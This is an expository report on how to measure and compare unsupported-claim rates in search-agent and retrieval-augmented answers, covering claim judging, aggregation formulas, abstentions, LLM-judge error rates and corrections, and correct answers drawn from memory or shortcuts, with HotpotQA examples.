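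Citations provide a narrower evidence set. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) checks each claim against the pages cited directly after it, then against the other pages cited in the response. It also uses pages that the search returned. Between 30% and 46% of claims had support in the citations directly after them. An evaluator who checked only those citations would count the rest as unsupported, even those that another retrieved page supports.

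### Judging each claim

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, has a judge decide whether the evidence supports a claim, contradicts it, or is insufficient. "Insufficient" covers weak support, missing evidence and irrelevant pages. It also covers pages that failed to load, so a broken link can make a sound claim look unsupported.

The rate depends heavily on what the evaluator does with the open cases. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against Google results. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted nine and left 135 open. Those verdicts can produce three very different rates:

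| Treatment of the open cases | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as unsupported | (9 + 135) / 320 | 45.0% |
| Count them as acceptable | 9 / 320 | 2.8% |
| Leave them out altogether | 9 / (9 + 176) | 4.9% |

The first row is correct under the definition used here, because a claim that the evidence neither confirms nor contradicts is still unsupported. Song and colleagues also combined these claims with contradicted ones, because there were so few contradictions. *ragR* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating systems that retrieve text, gave its human annotators a similar rule for checking reference answers against retrieved passages. A statement was unsupported if the passages contradicted it, if they contained too little evidence for it, or if it required outside knowledge.

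Some software applies the rule in the second row under the name "faithfulness". *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used the tool DeepEval, which penalises only claims that contradict the supplied text. Systems that retrieved text scored between 0.893 and 0.902. A version with no text scored 0.978, even though every claim it made was unsupported, because there was nothing for its claims to contradict. Readers can therefore interpret a faithfulness score only if they know which rule produced it.

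### Why the judge needs both paragraphs at once

To save effort, an evaluator may show the judge one passage at a time and accept a claim if any single passage supports it. This works for "Andrew Wood died days before 'Apple' was due out", which needs only the article on Mother Love Bone. It fails for "Malfunkshun's singer died days before 'Apple' was due out". The article on *Return to Olympus* identifies the singer but doesn't mention "Apple", and the article on Mother Love Bone doesn't mention Malfunkshun. The judge therefore rejects the claim, even though the two articles together support it.

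Splitting claims more finely sometimes helps, because each part may then need only one passage, but a comparison such as "Iron Maiden and AC/DC come from different countries" always needs both articles.

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, used HotpotQA to measure the effect of a gate that blocked any answer with too little support or too much contradiction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote answers of one to three sentences from the marked paragraphs, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite split the answers into claims, and GPT-5 judged whether the text supported each claim, contradicted it or did neither.

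The test set had 264 answers with a claim deliberately altered to contradict the text, for example by negating it. A majority of a three-model panel had to agree that each alteration produced a contradiction. Another 203 answers were unaltered, and blocking one of these counted as a false block. The gate caught all 264 altered answers whether GPT-5 read the passages joined together or one at a time, but the false blocks differed greatly:

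| Minimum support required | False blocks, passages joined | False blocks, one passage at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.4% | 35.0% |
| 0.9 | 22.7% | 45.0% |

At the lower threshold, reading one passage at a time produced about 5.5 times as many false blocks as joining the passages. Koomullil gives the factor as 2.3 in the text, which doesn't match the table of results. The 6.4% is the lowest result from a range of thresholds, so it is probably optimistic, but joining the passages helped at both thresholds shown here.

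The pilot is good evidence for joining passages but weaker evidence that the gate finds unsupported claims in general, because every planted error contradicted the text. A simpler rule that looked only for contradictions caught 97.7% of the altered answers, with 4.4% false blocks. These results don't show how well the gate would handle the claim about Kevin, which the paragraphs neither support nor contradict.

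Joining evidence from two paragraphs is also easy, but an agent may retrieve dozens, which gives the judge far more text to read. To handle this, *AgenticFinBench* lets its auditor search the full record and cite several excerpts for one claim, as long as the auditor explains how they support the claim together.

### Three ways to combine the verdicts

Suppose that an evaluator has checked *N* answers. Answer *i* contains *n*ᵢ claims, of which *u*ᵢ are unsupported. The claim-level rate pools all the claims:

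claim-level rate = (*u*₁ + … + *u*_N) / (*n*₁ + … + *n*_N).

The mean of per-answer rates gives each answer equal weight, however long it is:

mean per-answer rate = (*u*₁/*n*₁ + … + *u*_N/*n*_N) / *N*.

The third measure is the share of answers with any unsupported claim:

share of answers affected = (number of answers with *u*ᵢ ≥ 1) / *N*.

This last figure is 1 minus the share of fully supported answers. Four invented answers show how far apart the three can be:

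| Answer | Claims | Unsupported | Rate for this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Total | 20 | 2 | |

The claim-level rate is 2/20, or 10%. The mean per-answer rate is higher, at (100 + 0 + 0 + 10)/4, or 27.5%, because the single claim in answer 1 counts as much as all ten in answer 4. The share of answers with at least one unsupported claim is 2/4, or 50%.

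The claim-level rate gives the most weight to long answers. The mean per-answer rate avoids this, but one unsupported claim in a very short answer can have a disproportionate effect on it. The share of answers affected is the easiest to combine with accuracy, but longer answers are more likely to count as affected. If every claim had the same independent chance *p* of being unsupported, an answer with *n* claims would contain at least one unsupported claim with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 4%, this probability is 34% for ten claims and 87% for fifty.

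*AgenticFinBench* found this pattern when it sorted the answers of one agent, Kimi K3, into four equal groups by number of claims. From the group with the fewest claims to the group with the most, the share of answers containing an unconfirmed claim rose from 43% to 81%, while the share of individual claims that were unconfirmed stayed between 3.6% and 4.6%.

In practice, however, unconfirmed claims cluster in some answers rather than occurring independently. Kimi K3 averaged 73 claims per answer, and 4.25% of all its claims were unconfirmed. If these had been spread at random over answers of average length, about 96% of answers would have contained at least one, but only 61% did. The worst tenth of the questions accounted for 62% of the unconfirmed claims.

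The choice of formula can also reverse a comparison between agents. Running on Pi, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 127 claims per answer and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 49. A smaller share of DeepSeek's claims were unconfirmed (2.0% against 3.5%), but a larger share of its answers contained at least one unconfirmed claim (66.5% against 24.8%).

Averaging the rates of individual answers instead of pooling all claims can also change how systems rank. DeepSeek in the WorkBuddy app had a lower pooled rate than GPT-5.6 Sol on Pi (2.7% against 3.5%) but a slightly higher mean per-answer rate (2.8% against 2.65%).

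Reports from working systems often give only the share of answers that contain unsupported claims. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) compares two customer-support agents in 800 conversations each. Assessors found unsupported claims in 5.0% of answers from an agent trained to copy a stronger model, and in 0.6% of answers from an agent whose training penalised such claims. Part of the gap could come from a difference in the number of claims per answer, as with NEMORI and SimpleMem.

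All three formulas give every claim equal weight, so an error about Wood's brother counts as much as one about the name of the band. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* therefore proposes scores that take importance into account.

### What to do with abstentions

An abstention such as "the passages do not say" makes no claim about the world, so its per-answer rate is 0/0. Adding one abstention to the four invented answers changes the results as follows:

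| Treatment of the abstention | Claim-level rate | Mean per-answer rate | Answers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 10% | 27.5% | 50% |
| Count it as an answer with a rate of 0% | 10% | 22% | 40% |
| Count it as one unsupported claim | 14.3% | 42% | 60% |

The second option lets a system improve two of its scores by answering fewer questions. The third can raise the unsupported-claim rate of a system that declines to answer when it lacks information, and RAGAS can have this effect. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tested RAGAS on 20 answers to questions that the supplied text covered only in part. RAGAS counted statements such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported, along with advice and arithmetic on figures from the text. It gave all 20 answers less than full marks, including five that the paper's author had judged free of unsupported claims. The paper concludes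 that such scores don't suit tests where withholding an answer is correct, but it doesn't call this a flaw, because RAGAS measures whether a response stays within its text.

In Koomullil's pilot, Claude declined to answer 22 of the 225 unaltered questions, and the false-block rate leaves these out. Counting them as false blocks would have raised the rate from 6.4% to 15.6%. In an earlier version of the pilot, this mistake shifted the rate by 24 percentage points. Koomullil recommends deciding before the test how to treat refusals, and reporting their number. For HotpotQA, this means giving the abstention rate next to the unsupported-claim rate, so readers can see how many questions the unsupported-claim rate covers.

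### Searching for the answer in the retrieved text

Splitting and judging claims takes many calls to a language model. Checking whether the reference answer appears anywhere in the text an agent retrieved takes much less computation. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this check to train and evaluate agents. The program converts both texts to lower case and records a hit if any accepted form of the answer appears in a search result. It searches only the text the agent received, which was at most three passages per search, cut off at a fixed length.

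They then report the share of correct answers that had a hit. On HotpotQA, this share was 79.3% for a small model trained with Search-R1, a common training method for search agents, and 93.6% for the same model trained with their own method. The remaining correct answers may have come from memory, but some may be cases the check can't handle.

Liu and colleagues measured how often the check misses good evidence by running it on the marked supporting documents for 90,447 HotpotQA training questions. It failed to find the answer for 3.61% of the questions. Almost all the failures were on yes-or-no questions, which make up 6.06% of the set, because a document can support the answer "yes" without containing the word. Without those questions, the check missed 34 of 84,966 answers (0.040%), all because of formatting.

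The check also seems to record false hits. It missed about 3,235 of the 5,481 yes-or-no questions, so it recorded a hit for the other 2,246 or so. Most of these hits are probably accidental, because the program looks for letters rather than whole words, and "no" appears inside "known" and "north".

Liu and colleagues didn't measure how often the answer appears in text that doesn't support it, which can easily happen in HotpotQA. The article on *Return to Olympus* contains the answer "Malfunkshun" but nothing about "Apple". If a question asks which of two basketball players played for more teams, either player's article might name the right one without showing who played for more.

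The check also doesn't cover the explanation, so it would miss the claim about Kevin. It can show with little effort that the answer to an ordinary question probably never appeared in an agent's input, but it can't replace a claim-by-claim check.

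## How reliable are the judges that decide whether a claim is supported?

A support judge can err by flagging a claim that the evidence supports or by passing one that it doesn't. Most recent evaluations use a language model as the judge because people cannot read tens of thousands of claims, so researchers have to measure how often the model makes each error.

### Checking a judge against people

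Researchers usually check a judge by having two people label a sample of claims. Both people read the same evidence as the judge, but don't see its verdicts or each other's labels. The researchers compare the labels, settle any disagreements, and calculate the judge's catch rate, which is the share of unsupported claims it flags, and its false-flag rate, which is the share of supported claims it flags. Overall accuracy can't replace these two rates, because if 5% of claims are unsupported, a judge that passes every claim is 95% accurate without catching any of the unsupported ones.

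*Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests whether language models back up medical claims with exact quotes, compared its judge with two annotators on 70 pairs of claims and quotes. They rated whether each quote supported its claim fully, partially or not at all. The judge agreed with the annotators on 91.4% and 88.6% of the pairs, about as often as they agreed with each other (91.4%). But whenever the judge disagreed with an annotator, six times with the first and eight with the second, it gave the lower rating. It would therefore tend to overstate the rate of unsupported claims, whether or not partial support counted as support.

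The 70 pairs were not a random sample. The researchers picked 30 that the judge had called fully supported, 30 that it had called partially supported, and ten that it had called neither. Sampling by verdict provides enough flagged claims to study, but it can make the catch rate look too high. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 claims, and people check 50 flagged and 50 passed claims. They find that 45 of the flagged claims and two of the passed claims are unsupported. Within the sample, the judge caught 45 of 47 unsupported claims, or 96%. But the 50 passed claims represent 900, of which about 36 would be unsupported. The real catch rate is therefore about 90 out of 126, or 71%.

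*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) also balanced its samples by verdict, using Gemini-3 Flash's verdicts. Gemini-3 Flash missed none of the 46 claims that one annotator considered unsupported, and GPT-5.2 missed one. Both models could catch a smaller share of the unsupported claims among all the audited claims. GPT-5.2 also flagged 12 claims that the other annotator considered supported, possibly because its instructions were stricter about overstatement.

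Human labels can be unreliable too. In *The Reasoning Trap* (2026), 11 people marked whether outputs contained an unsupported claim, and in one group their agreement was barely better than chance. A judge that matched any one person in that group would have disagreed with most of the others.

### Cohen's kappa

Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance. Let *p*ₒ be the share of claims on which two raters agree, and *p*ₑ the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Then

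κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label is rare. *Can AI Validate Science?* (2025) gives an example in which two annotators looked for claims among the 667 sentences of a paper. One marked five sentences and the other six, with four in common. They agreed on 99.55% of the sentences, but nearly all of these were obviously not claims, so kappa was only about 0.72.

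The same judge can therefore have a very different kappa on different data. Take an invented judge with a catch rate of 90% and a false-flag rate of 10%:

| Unsupported claims in the data | Agreement with correct labels | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 50.0% | 0.80 |
| 20% | 90% | 64.4% | 0.72 |
| 5% | 90% | 82.4% | 0.43 |
| 1% | 90% | 88.4% | 0.14 |

A kappa of 0.80 on a balanced test set is a poor predictor of how well the judge will do on an agent that rarely makes unsupported claims. The judge's false positive and false negative rates are more useful, provided they stay the same across datasets.

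### The same citations, 3% or 18% unsupported

Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, used five judges to check the same answers, which four language models had written to questions about scientific literature. Each judge decided whether the cited passages supported the sentences that cited them. The share of citations judged unsupported was as low as about 3% with AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to check citations, and about 14% to 18% with DeBERTa-NLI, a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another.

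Goo and colleagues had tested all five judges on 208 pairs of claims and passages from SciFact, a dataset with human labels:

| Judge | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims flagged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 54% | 10% | 0.46 |
| OpenScholar's judge | 92% | 50% | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 54% | 0.31 |
| RAGAS | 96% | 70% | 0.20 |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 97% | 75% | 0.16 |

The strict judges caught nearly all the unsupported claims but also flagged at least half of the supported ones. Goo and colleagues conclude that much of the rise from 3% to 18% comes from strict judges rejecting supported citations. They are probably right, but the 3% figure is also unreliable, because AttrScore-3B missed nearly half of the unsupported claims.

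Three of the judges also give each claim a score, so they can be compared at equal strictness. Goo and colleagues compared them by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. AttrScore-3B, DeBERTa-NLI and GPT-4o had similar AUCs, between 0.87 and 0.90. They differed mainly in how much support they required to pass a claim.

The prompt also affects a judge's reliability. On another 802 SciFact pairs, AttrScore-3B caught 48% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 6% of the supported ones. With a different prompt, the same model caught 72% and wrongly flagged 13%.

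The judges also disagreed about which citations to flag. The published agreement figures imply that, in a sample of 300, AttrScore-3B flagged 13 citations and DeBERTa-NLI flagged 53, but both flagged only nine of the same ones. GPT-4o flagged 20, five of which AttrScore-3B also flagged.

### Two judges without human labels

In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) found a similar gap when they audited Reddit Answers, a search feature that writes answers from Reddit comments. They split a sample of answers into 2,000 claims and checked each against three sets of comments: those quoted in the answer, those listed as sources but not quoted, and the eight most similar unused comments from the retrieved threads.

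MiniCheck, a model built for checking claims against documents, found no support in any of the three sets for 28.8% of the claims, and GPT-4o-mini found none for 11.0%. Both judges flagged the same 8.7% of the claims, and at least one flagged 31.1%. Agreement between the judges, measured by kappa, was 0.42 for the quoted comments and 0.09 for the unused ones.

The true rate of unsupported claims could be below 8.7% or above 31.1%, because both judges could wrongly flag the same heavily paraphrased claims or miss the same unsupported ones. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found that judges comparing pairs of systems tend to make the same mistakes, and that a majority vote of five did no better than the best single judge. Goyal and colleagues had no human labels for the claims, and say that their figures can't identify the true rate. Some comparisons may still hold, such as the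 finding that answers about finance had the highest unsupported-claim rate under both judges, at 37.5% under MiniCheck and 13.5% under GPT-4o-mini.

### Correcting the rate for the judge's errors

If researchers know a judge's error rates, they can correct the rate it reports. Let *r* be the true unsupported-claim rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-flag rate. The judge flags a share *c* of the unsupported claims and a share *f* of the supported ones, so it reports

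*q* = *r* × *c* + (1 − *r*) × *f*.

Solving for *r* gives

*r* = (*q* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*).

Suppose 5% of claims are unsupported, and the judge flags 90% of those and 10% of supported claims. The share of all claims it flags is then 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.14, or 14%. About two-thirds of the flagged claims are false alarms, because supported claims far outnumber unsupported ones. The correction recovers the true rate: (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05.

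This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and which epidemiologists use to correct disease rates for errors in medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges and show how to calculate its margin of error. If the judge checked *n* claims, and people labelled *m*ₛ supported and *m*ᵤ unsupported claims to measure its error rates, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

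[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*ₛ + *r*² *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*ᵤ] / (*c* − *f*)².

In the example, with 2,000 claims and human labels for 100 supported and 100 unsupported ones, the margin of error is about plus or minus seven percentage points, so the corrected 5% could be anywhere from 0% to 12%. When unsupported claims are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the false-flag rate, so labeling more supported claims helps. Splitting the same 200 labels into 180 supported and 20 unsupported claims reduces the margin to just under six points.

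Even these margins are too narrow if claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. To allow for this, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) resamples whole papers when it applies the correction to a judge that compares reviewers' comments on scientific papers. An evaluation on HotpotQA could resample whole questions.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that when a judge flags nothing and reports a rate of 0%, the true rate could be anything, and it can't be estimated without independent human data.

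The correction also fails if the error rates were measured on claims unlike those in the evaluation. On SciFact, DeBERTa-NLI flags 75% of supported claims and 97% of unsupported ones. If it flags 16% of the agents' citations as unsupported, the corrected rate is (0.16 − 0.75) / (0.97 − 0.75), or about −268%. At its SciFact rates, it would flag at least 75% of any set of claims, so it must have flagged the agents' citations far less readily than the SciFact claims.

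Goo and colleagues set a threshold for AttrScore-3B to catch 90% of answers paired with the wrong passage from the same paper. At that threshold, it caught only 37% of the unsupported SciFact claims, where the passage was on the right topic but contradicted the claim. HotpotQA's distractor paragraphs share words with the question, so a judge tested only on obviously unrelated text would probably do worse on them.

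### How different error rates can reverse a comparison

Suppose that system A makes unsupported claims 5% of the time and system B 8% of the time. The judge catches 90% of the unsupported claims from both. But system A paraphrases more, and the judge flags 10% of its supported claims, compared with 5% of system B's:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 5% | 8% |
| Rate the judge reports | 14% | 11.8% |
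| Corrected with system A's error rates | 5% | 2.3% |
| Corrected with each system's own error rates | 5% | 8% |

System B looks better than system A in the judge's report, even though it is worse. Correcting both systems with the error rates measured on system A makes this mistake slightly larger. The ranking is correct only when each system is corrected with error rates measured on its own answers.

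*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to mathematics and biology exam questions. They judged whether answers were correct rather than supported, but the same arithmetic applies. Fiedler measured how well each judge told right answers from wrong ones with Youden's *J*, which is *c* − *f* in this report's notation. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

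The judge Gemma 4 31B had a *J* of 0.64 on one model's answers and 0.67 on the other's in mathematics, but 0.18 and 0.53 in biology. In biology, using one set of error rates for both models could produce a confident estimate that the better model was worse. The correction divides by *J*, so any difference in how the judge treats the two models has a larger effect when *J* is small. In one of Fiedler's simulations with a weak judge, a shared correction was less accurate than no correction.

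When two systems are close, a small difference in how accurately the judge scores each one can reverse the result. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a judge recognises good outputs from a new system 3 points less often than those from the old one. A true improvement of 2 points then appears as a loss of 0.25 points.

Judges may also treat systems differently because of their own knowledge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. It recommends measuring error rates separately for each pair of judge and model. A support judge that relies on memory could similarly pass a familiar claim that the evidence doesn't mention.

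### A judge that counted reported errors

A judge can follow its instructions correctly and still measure the wrong thing. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which three agents planned a trip together. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination, and the experiment tested whether the error would spread when all the agents could read each other's messages.

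The original judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared each message with six facts about the trip and flagged every fact that the message contradicted. The share of flagged facts was 28.9% when the agents did not communicate and 55.4% when they read each other's messages. Rodrigues had interpreted the difference as agents picking up errors from their teammates. But the judge also flagged messages that pointed out an error, for example by noting that the booking record listed Lisbon while the task said Barcelona.

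Rodrigues then had three other models label each fact again, separating wrong values that an agent stated as its own from those it attributed to someone else:

| | No communication | All messages shared |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value stated as the agent's own | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| Wrong value attributed to another source | 14.8% | 36.9% |

Nearly all of the increase came from agents reporting the wrong value as someone else's claim. Of the 50 messages from the booking agent's teammates under full sharing, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another source, one gave the right destination, and none adopted the wrong destination.

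Rodrigues withdrew the claim that errors had spread. It is less certain whether sharing messages affects the agents' own errors. In later trials with two Claude models as judges, the rate at which agents stated wrong values as their own fell by 5.1 points if both judges had to agree, but rose by 1.6 points if one was enough. The three models that relabelled the original messages agreed well on whether an agent stated a wrong value as its own (kappa 0.76), but no person has yet checked their labels.

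The same thing could happen with a HotpotQA agent that compares its sources. Suppose it writes, "One page names Stone Gossard as Malfunkshun's singer, but the article on the album names Andrew Wood." A judge should check whether the first page names Gossard, and not treat the agent as claiming that he was the singer.

### Test items that give away the verdict

Researchers often test judges on text they have altered, because they then know the correct verdict. *ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) shows with HotpotQA questions that the alteration itself can reveal that verdict. The systems tested judge evidence sufficiency, which is whether a set of passages contains the complete chain of facts needed to answer a question.

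In the question about the Radiohead singer's birthday, an evaluator can break the chain by replacing Thom Yorke's name with someone else's in the article about him and leaving the band's article unchanged. A system passes if it scores the original passages higher than the altered ones. On 2,214 such pairs, 11 systems had success rates between 73.2% and 99.8%, counting each tie as half a success.

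Han and colleagues then tried a language model that only measured how predictable each passage's wording was. It succeeded on 99.7% of the pairs, even though it never compared the passages and so could not detect whether the chain was intact. A strange name in an article about Yorke is enough to make the wording less predictable. A near-perfect score on this test is therefore no evidence that a system can follow a chain of facts.

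They also built a fairer test with two substitute names. The chain is intact if both articles use the same substitute and broken if they use different ones, and each altered article appears equally often in intact and broken chains. A method that scores the articles separately gets 0 on this test, and the maximum is 0.5. The 11 systems scored between 0.308 and 0.484, so they responded to the link between the articles. But a simple program got the full 0.5 by checking whether the name in the first article matched the title of the second. The test therefore shows that the systems can detect mismatched names, but not that they can follow the reasoning.

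On the full set of 2,276 pairs, the main model judge reacted about as strongly to a harmless edit that put the same new name in both articles as to one that broke the chain between them. Another judge, Gemma-4-31B-it, gave some passages different scores when the software batched the same items differently. Most scores did not change, but one moved by 0.992 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### What a paper needs to report

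Few support judges have been checked against human judgments on HotpotQA itself. ChainCheck uses HotpotQA passages, but its labels come from the edits, and nobody checked by hand whether the edited text read naturally. In Koomullil's pilot, a panel of models confirmed that the altered answers contradicted the text. *Long-Context Reasoning Through Proxy-Based Chain-of-Thought Tuning* (2026) uses GPT-5-mini to mark HotpotQA answers and cites 98% agreement with people, but that figure comes from a 2024 study that predates GPT-5-mini. The figure also covers only whether an answer matches the reference, which is easier to judge than whether two paragraphs support an explanation.

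Checking these judges properly would require human labels for claims from HotpotQA explanations, including claims that combine both paragraphs and plausible additions such as the one about Wood's brother. SciFact results are a poor substitute because AttrScore-3B and DeBERTa-NLI read each passage in short overlapping sections and accepted a claim if any one section supported it. This rule fails when the support is spread across two articles.

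For readers to compare its unsupported-claim rate with another paper's, a paper needs to state, besides how it split and counted the claims:

- the judge's exact version, its prompt, and the score at which it passes a claim;
- the evidence the judge saw, including any cuts and whether it read the passages together;
- how it treated partial support and claims that the system attributed to someone else;
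- how the researchers chose the human-labelled sample, how many supported and unsupported claims it contained, and how well the annotators agreed;
- the judge's catch rate and false-flag rate for each system; and
- the reported and corrected rates, with margins of error that allow for several claims coming from the same question.

The safest way to compare two papers that used different judges is to run one validated judge on both sets of outputs. This is possible only if the researchers kept the outputs and the evidence. Rodrigues could not re-score the first version of the trip-planning experiment because its runs had saved only the judge's summaries.

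## How can a correct answer come with unsupported claims?

A system can answer a HotpotQA question correctly even when the passages don't support everything it writes. The answer may come from the model's training, from a shortcut that skips part of the question, or from a lucky guess. The passages can also fully support the answer while the explanation adds details they don't contain. These causes can overlap, as when a system guesses between two bands partly from what it learned in training.

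### Memory

A model that remembers the facts from its training may answer correctly without using the passages. In an example from *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026), a model given no passages correctly answered "Mike Medavoy" to the question "Who founded the company that distributed the film UHF?" If it had added that Orion Pictures distributed the film, that claim would have been true but unsupported, because the model had no passages to support it.

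Researchers estimate how often this happens by giving a model only the question, which they call a closed-book test. *GRASP* ran this test with Gemini 3 Flash on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. It also tested the same model with the results of a single search, and as part of GRASP's own agent. The table shows exact match, then F1:

| Dataset | No passages | One search | GRASP's agent |
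|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 39.5 / 53.2 | 57.2 / 70.2 | 63.1 / 77.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 39.6 / 49.0 | 36.1 / 42.0 | 73.7 / 82.5 |
| MuSiQue | 17.8 / 29.1 | 26.6 / 46.6 | 50.5 / 65.1 |

On HotpotQA, the model's exact match without passages was 63% of the agent's. On MuSiQue it was 35%.

Fewer than 63% of the agent's correct HotpotQA answers may have come from memory. By the same arithmetic as for accuracy and full support, the share of questions that the model got right both as an agent and closed-book must lie between 2.6% and 39.5%. It is probably near the top of that range, because questions about well-known subjects are easier with or without passages. But even on questions the model got right both ways, the agent may have taken the answer from the passages.

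A closed-book test also misses questions for which the model needs only one fact from memory. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, retrieved five passages for each of 500 HotpotQA questions and had a model judge whether the passages contained enough information to answer. When the passages were insufficient, three leading models of the time answered more than 35% of those questions correctly. Joren and colleagues think that the models knew most of these answers from training. But models still gave many correct answers from insufficient passages after the researchers removed the questions that the models could answer closed-book.

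In some of those cases, the model took part of the answer from the passages and the rest from memory. One question asks which role the star of *Claudine's Return* played on "Married... with Children". The passages listed actresses but not their roles on the show, so the central claim of a correct answer had to come from the model's memory and was unsupported. Some of the other cases are probably errors by the judge, which was 93% accurate on a test set of 115 questions, none of them from HotpotQA.

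More capable models can answer more questions from memory. *Hi-Q* (Kim, Park and Han, 2026) describes a system that splits a question into smaller ones when its first search fails. In its closed-book tests, GPT-4o-mini had exact-match scores of 29.4% on HotpotQA and 13.1% on MuSiQue, while GPT-5 scored 25.0% on MuSiQue. When GPT-5 rewrote questions for the search tool, it also frequently inserted bridge entities that no search had returned. On the Malfunkshun question, that would mean searching for Andrew Wood before any passage had named him. Such a search may well find a passage that supports the final answer, but the agent might never retrieve anything that connects Wood to "Apple".

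Requiring a system to ground each answer in a document does not always make it less accurate. Kim and colleagues tested this requirement on 634 MuSiQue questions. The stricter version of their system had an exact match score of 47.6%, against 47.5% for the ordinary version.

Memory can also produce correct answers when the passages are wrong. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) replaced the search tool of 12 systems with a model that wrote a new document for every search. In one condition, they told this model to put severe factual errors in every document. The systems still answered many HotpotQA questions correctly, which the researchers attribute to memory. A few of the documents may have been less wrong than intended, because human annotators agreed with the intended label for factual accuracy only 85.5% of the time. Where the documents were wrong, they may have contradicted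 a correct answer. The paper's "reliability-aware score" still gives such answers full marks, so it doesn't measure support.

Answers from a model's memory can distort comparisons of search methods. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) tested two models without retrieval on its 3,869 evaluation questions. DeepSeek's exact match was 36.65%, and Qwen3-32B's was 18.58%. The researchers chose Qwen3-32B to write the answers so that they could attribute improvements to better searching. They treat its correct answers as dependent on the retrieved evidence, but this is only partly true, because the model answered almost a fifth of the questions correctly without any evidence.

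Another option is to remove the questions that models can answer from memory. *RECON* (2026), a test of agents' memory over long documents, gave all 1,604 of its questions to three models without the documents and dropped the 190 (11.8%) that at least two of the models answered correctly. A filtered version of HotpotQA would need new checks as models improve.

*GRASP* keeps every question but gives less weight to those that the model can already answer. It asks the model each question ten times without passages and records the share of correct answers, *r*. The weight of the question is

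*w* = −log₂ *r*.

GRASP gives a question a weight of 0 if the model always gets it right, 1 if the model gets it right half the time, and 3.32 if the model gets it right once in ten tries. It uses these weights to calculate how much text a system processes per correct answer, so a system gets little credit for searches it didn't need.

### Shortcuts

A model may find the answer from clues in the question without connecting all the facts. Yun and colleagues give the example "In which county is Mark Dismore's birthplace located?" A model received a paragraph stating that Greenfield is the county seat of Hancock County, Indiana, and correctly answered "Hancock County". When asked where Dismore was born, it replied that the question was unanswerable. It had apparently picked the county in the paragraph because the question asked for a county. If it had explained its answer by writing that Dismore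 was born in Greenfield, that claim would have been unsupported.

Whether a shortcut leads to an unsupported claim depends on what else the system has read. In the distractor setting, a system can find "Malfunkshun" in the article on *Return to Olympus* alone and still write a fully supported explanation that mentions "Apple", because it also has the other article. In the full-wiki setting, if an agent stops searching after reading only the *Return to Olympus* article, nothing it has read supports the part about "Apple".

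In *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) measured how much of a model's HotpotQA score could come from shortcuts. They call finding facts separately, without using one to select or interpret another, "disconnected reasoning". Their example is a question about which country became independent when the cold war began. One supporting paragraph gives the start of the cold war as 1947, and the other gives the date of India's independence. A model can answer "India" by finding the only paragraph that dates a country's independence, without checking when the cold war began.

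Their test has four steps:

1. Remove the cold war paragraph, and have the model answer from the remaining text with a confidence score.
2. Put that paragraph back, remove the one about India, and have the model answer again.
3. Keep the answer with the higher confidence score.
4. Calculate its F1, and compare it with the model's F1 when it had both paragraphs.

If the model answers "India" in the first step and gives a less confident answer in the second step, the test keeps "India". The model never had both paragraphs at once, so it cannot have connected them.

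For each question, the part of the score that survives is the lower of the two F1 values. Whatever is left over counts as the result of joining facts:

| F1 with both paragraphs | F1 of the kept answer | Survives without joining | Credited to joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last row gets nothing in either column, because a model can't lose points that it never earned.

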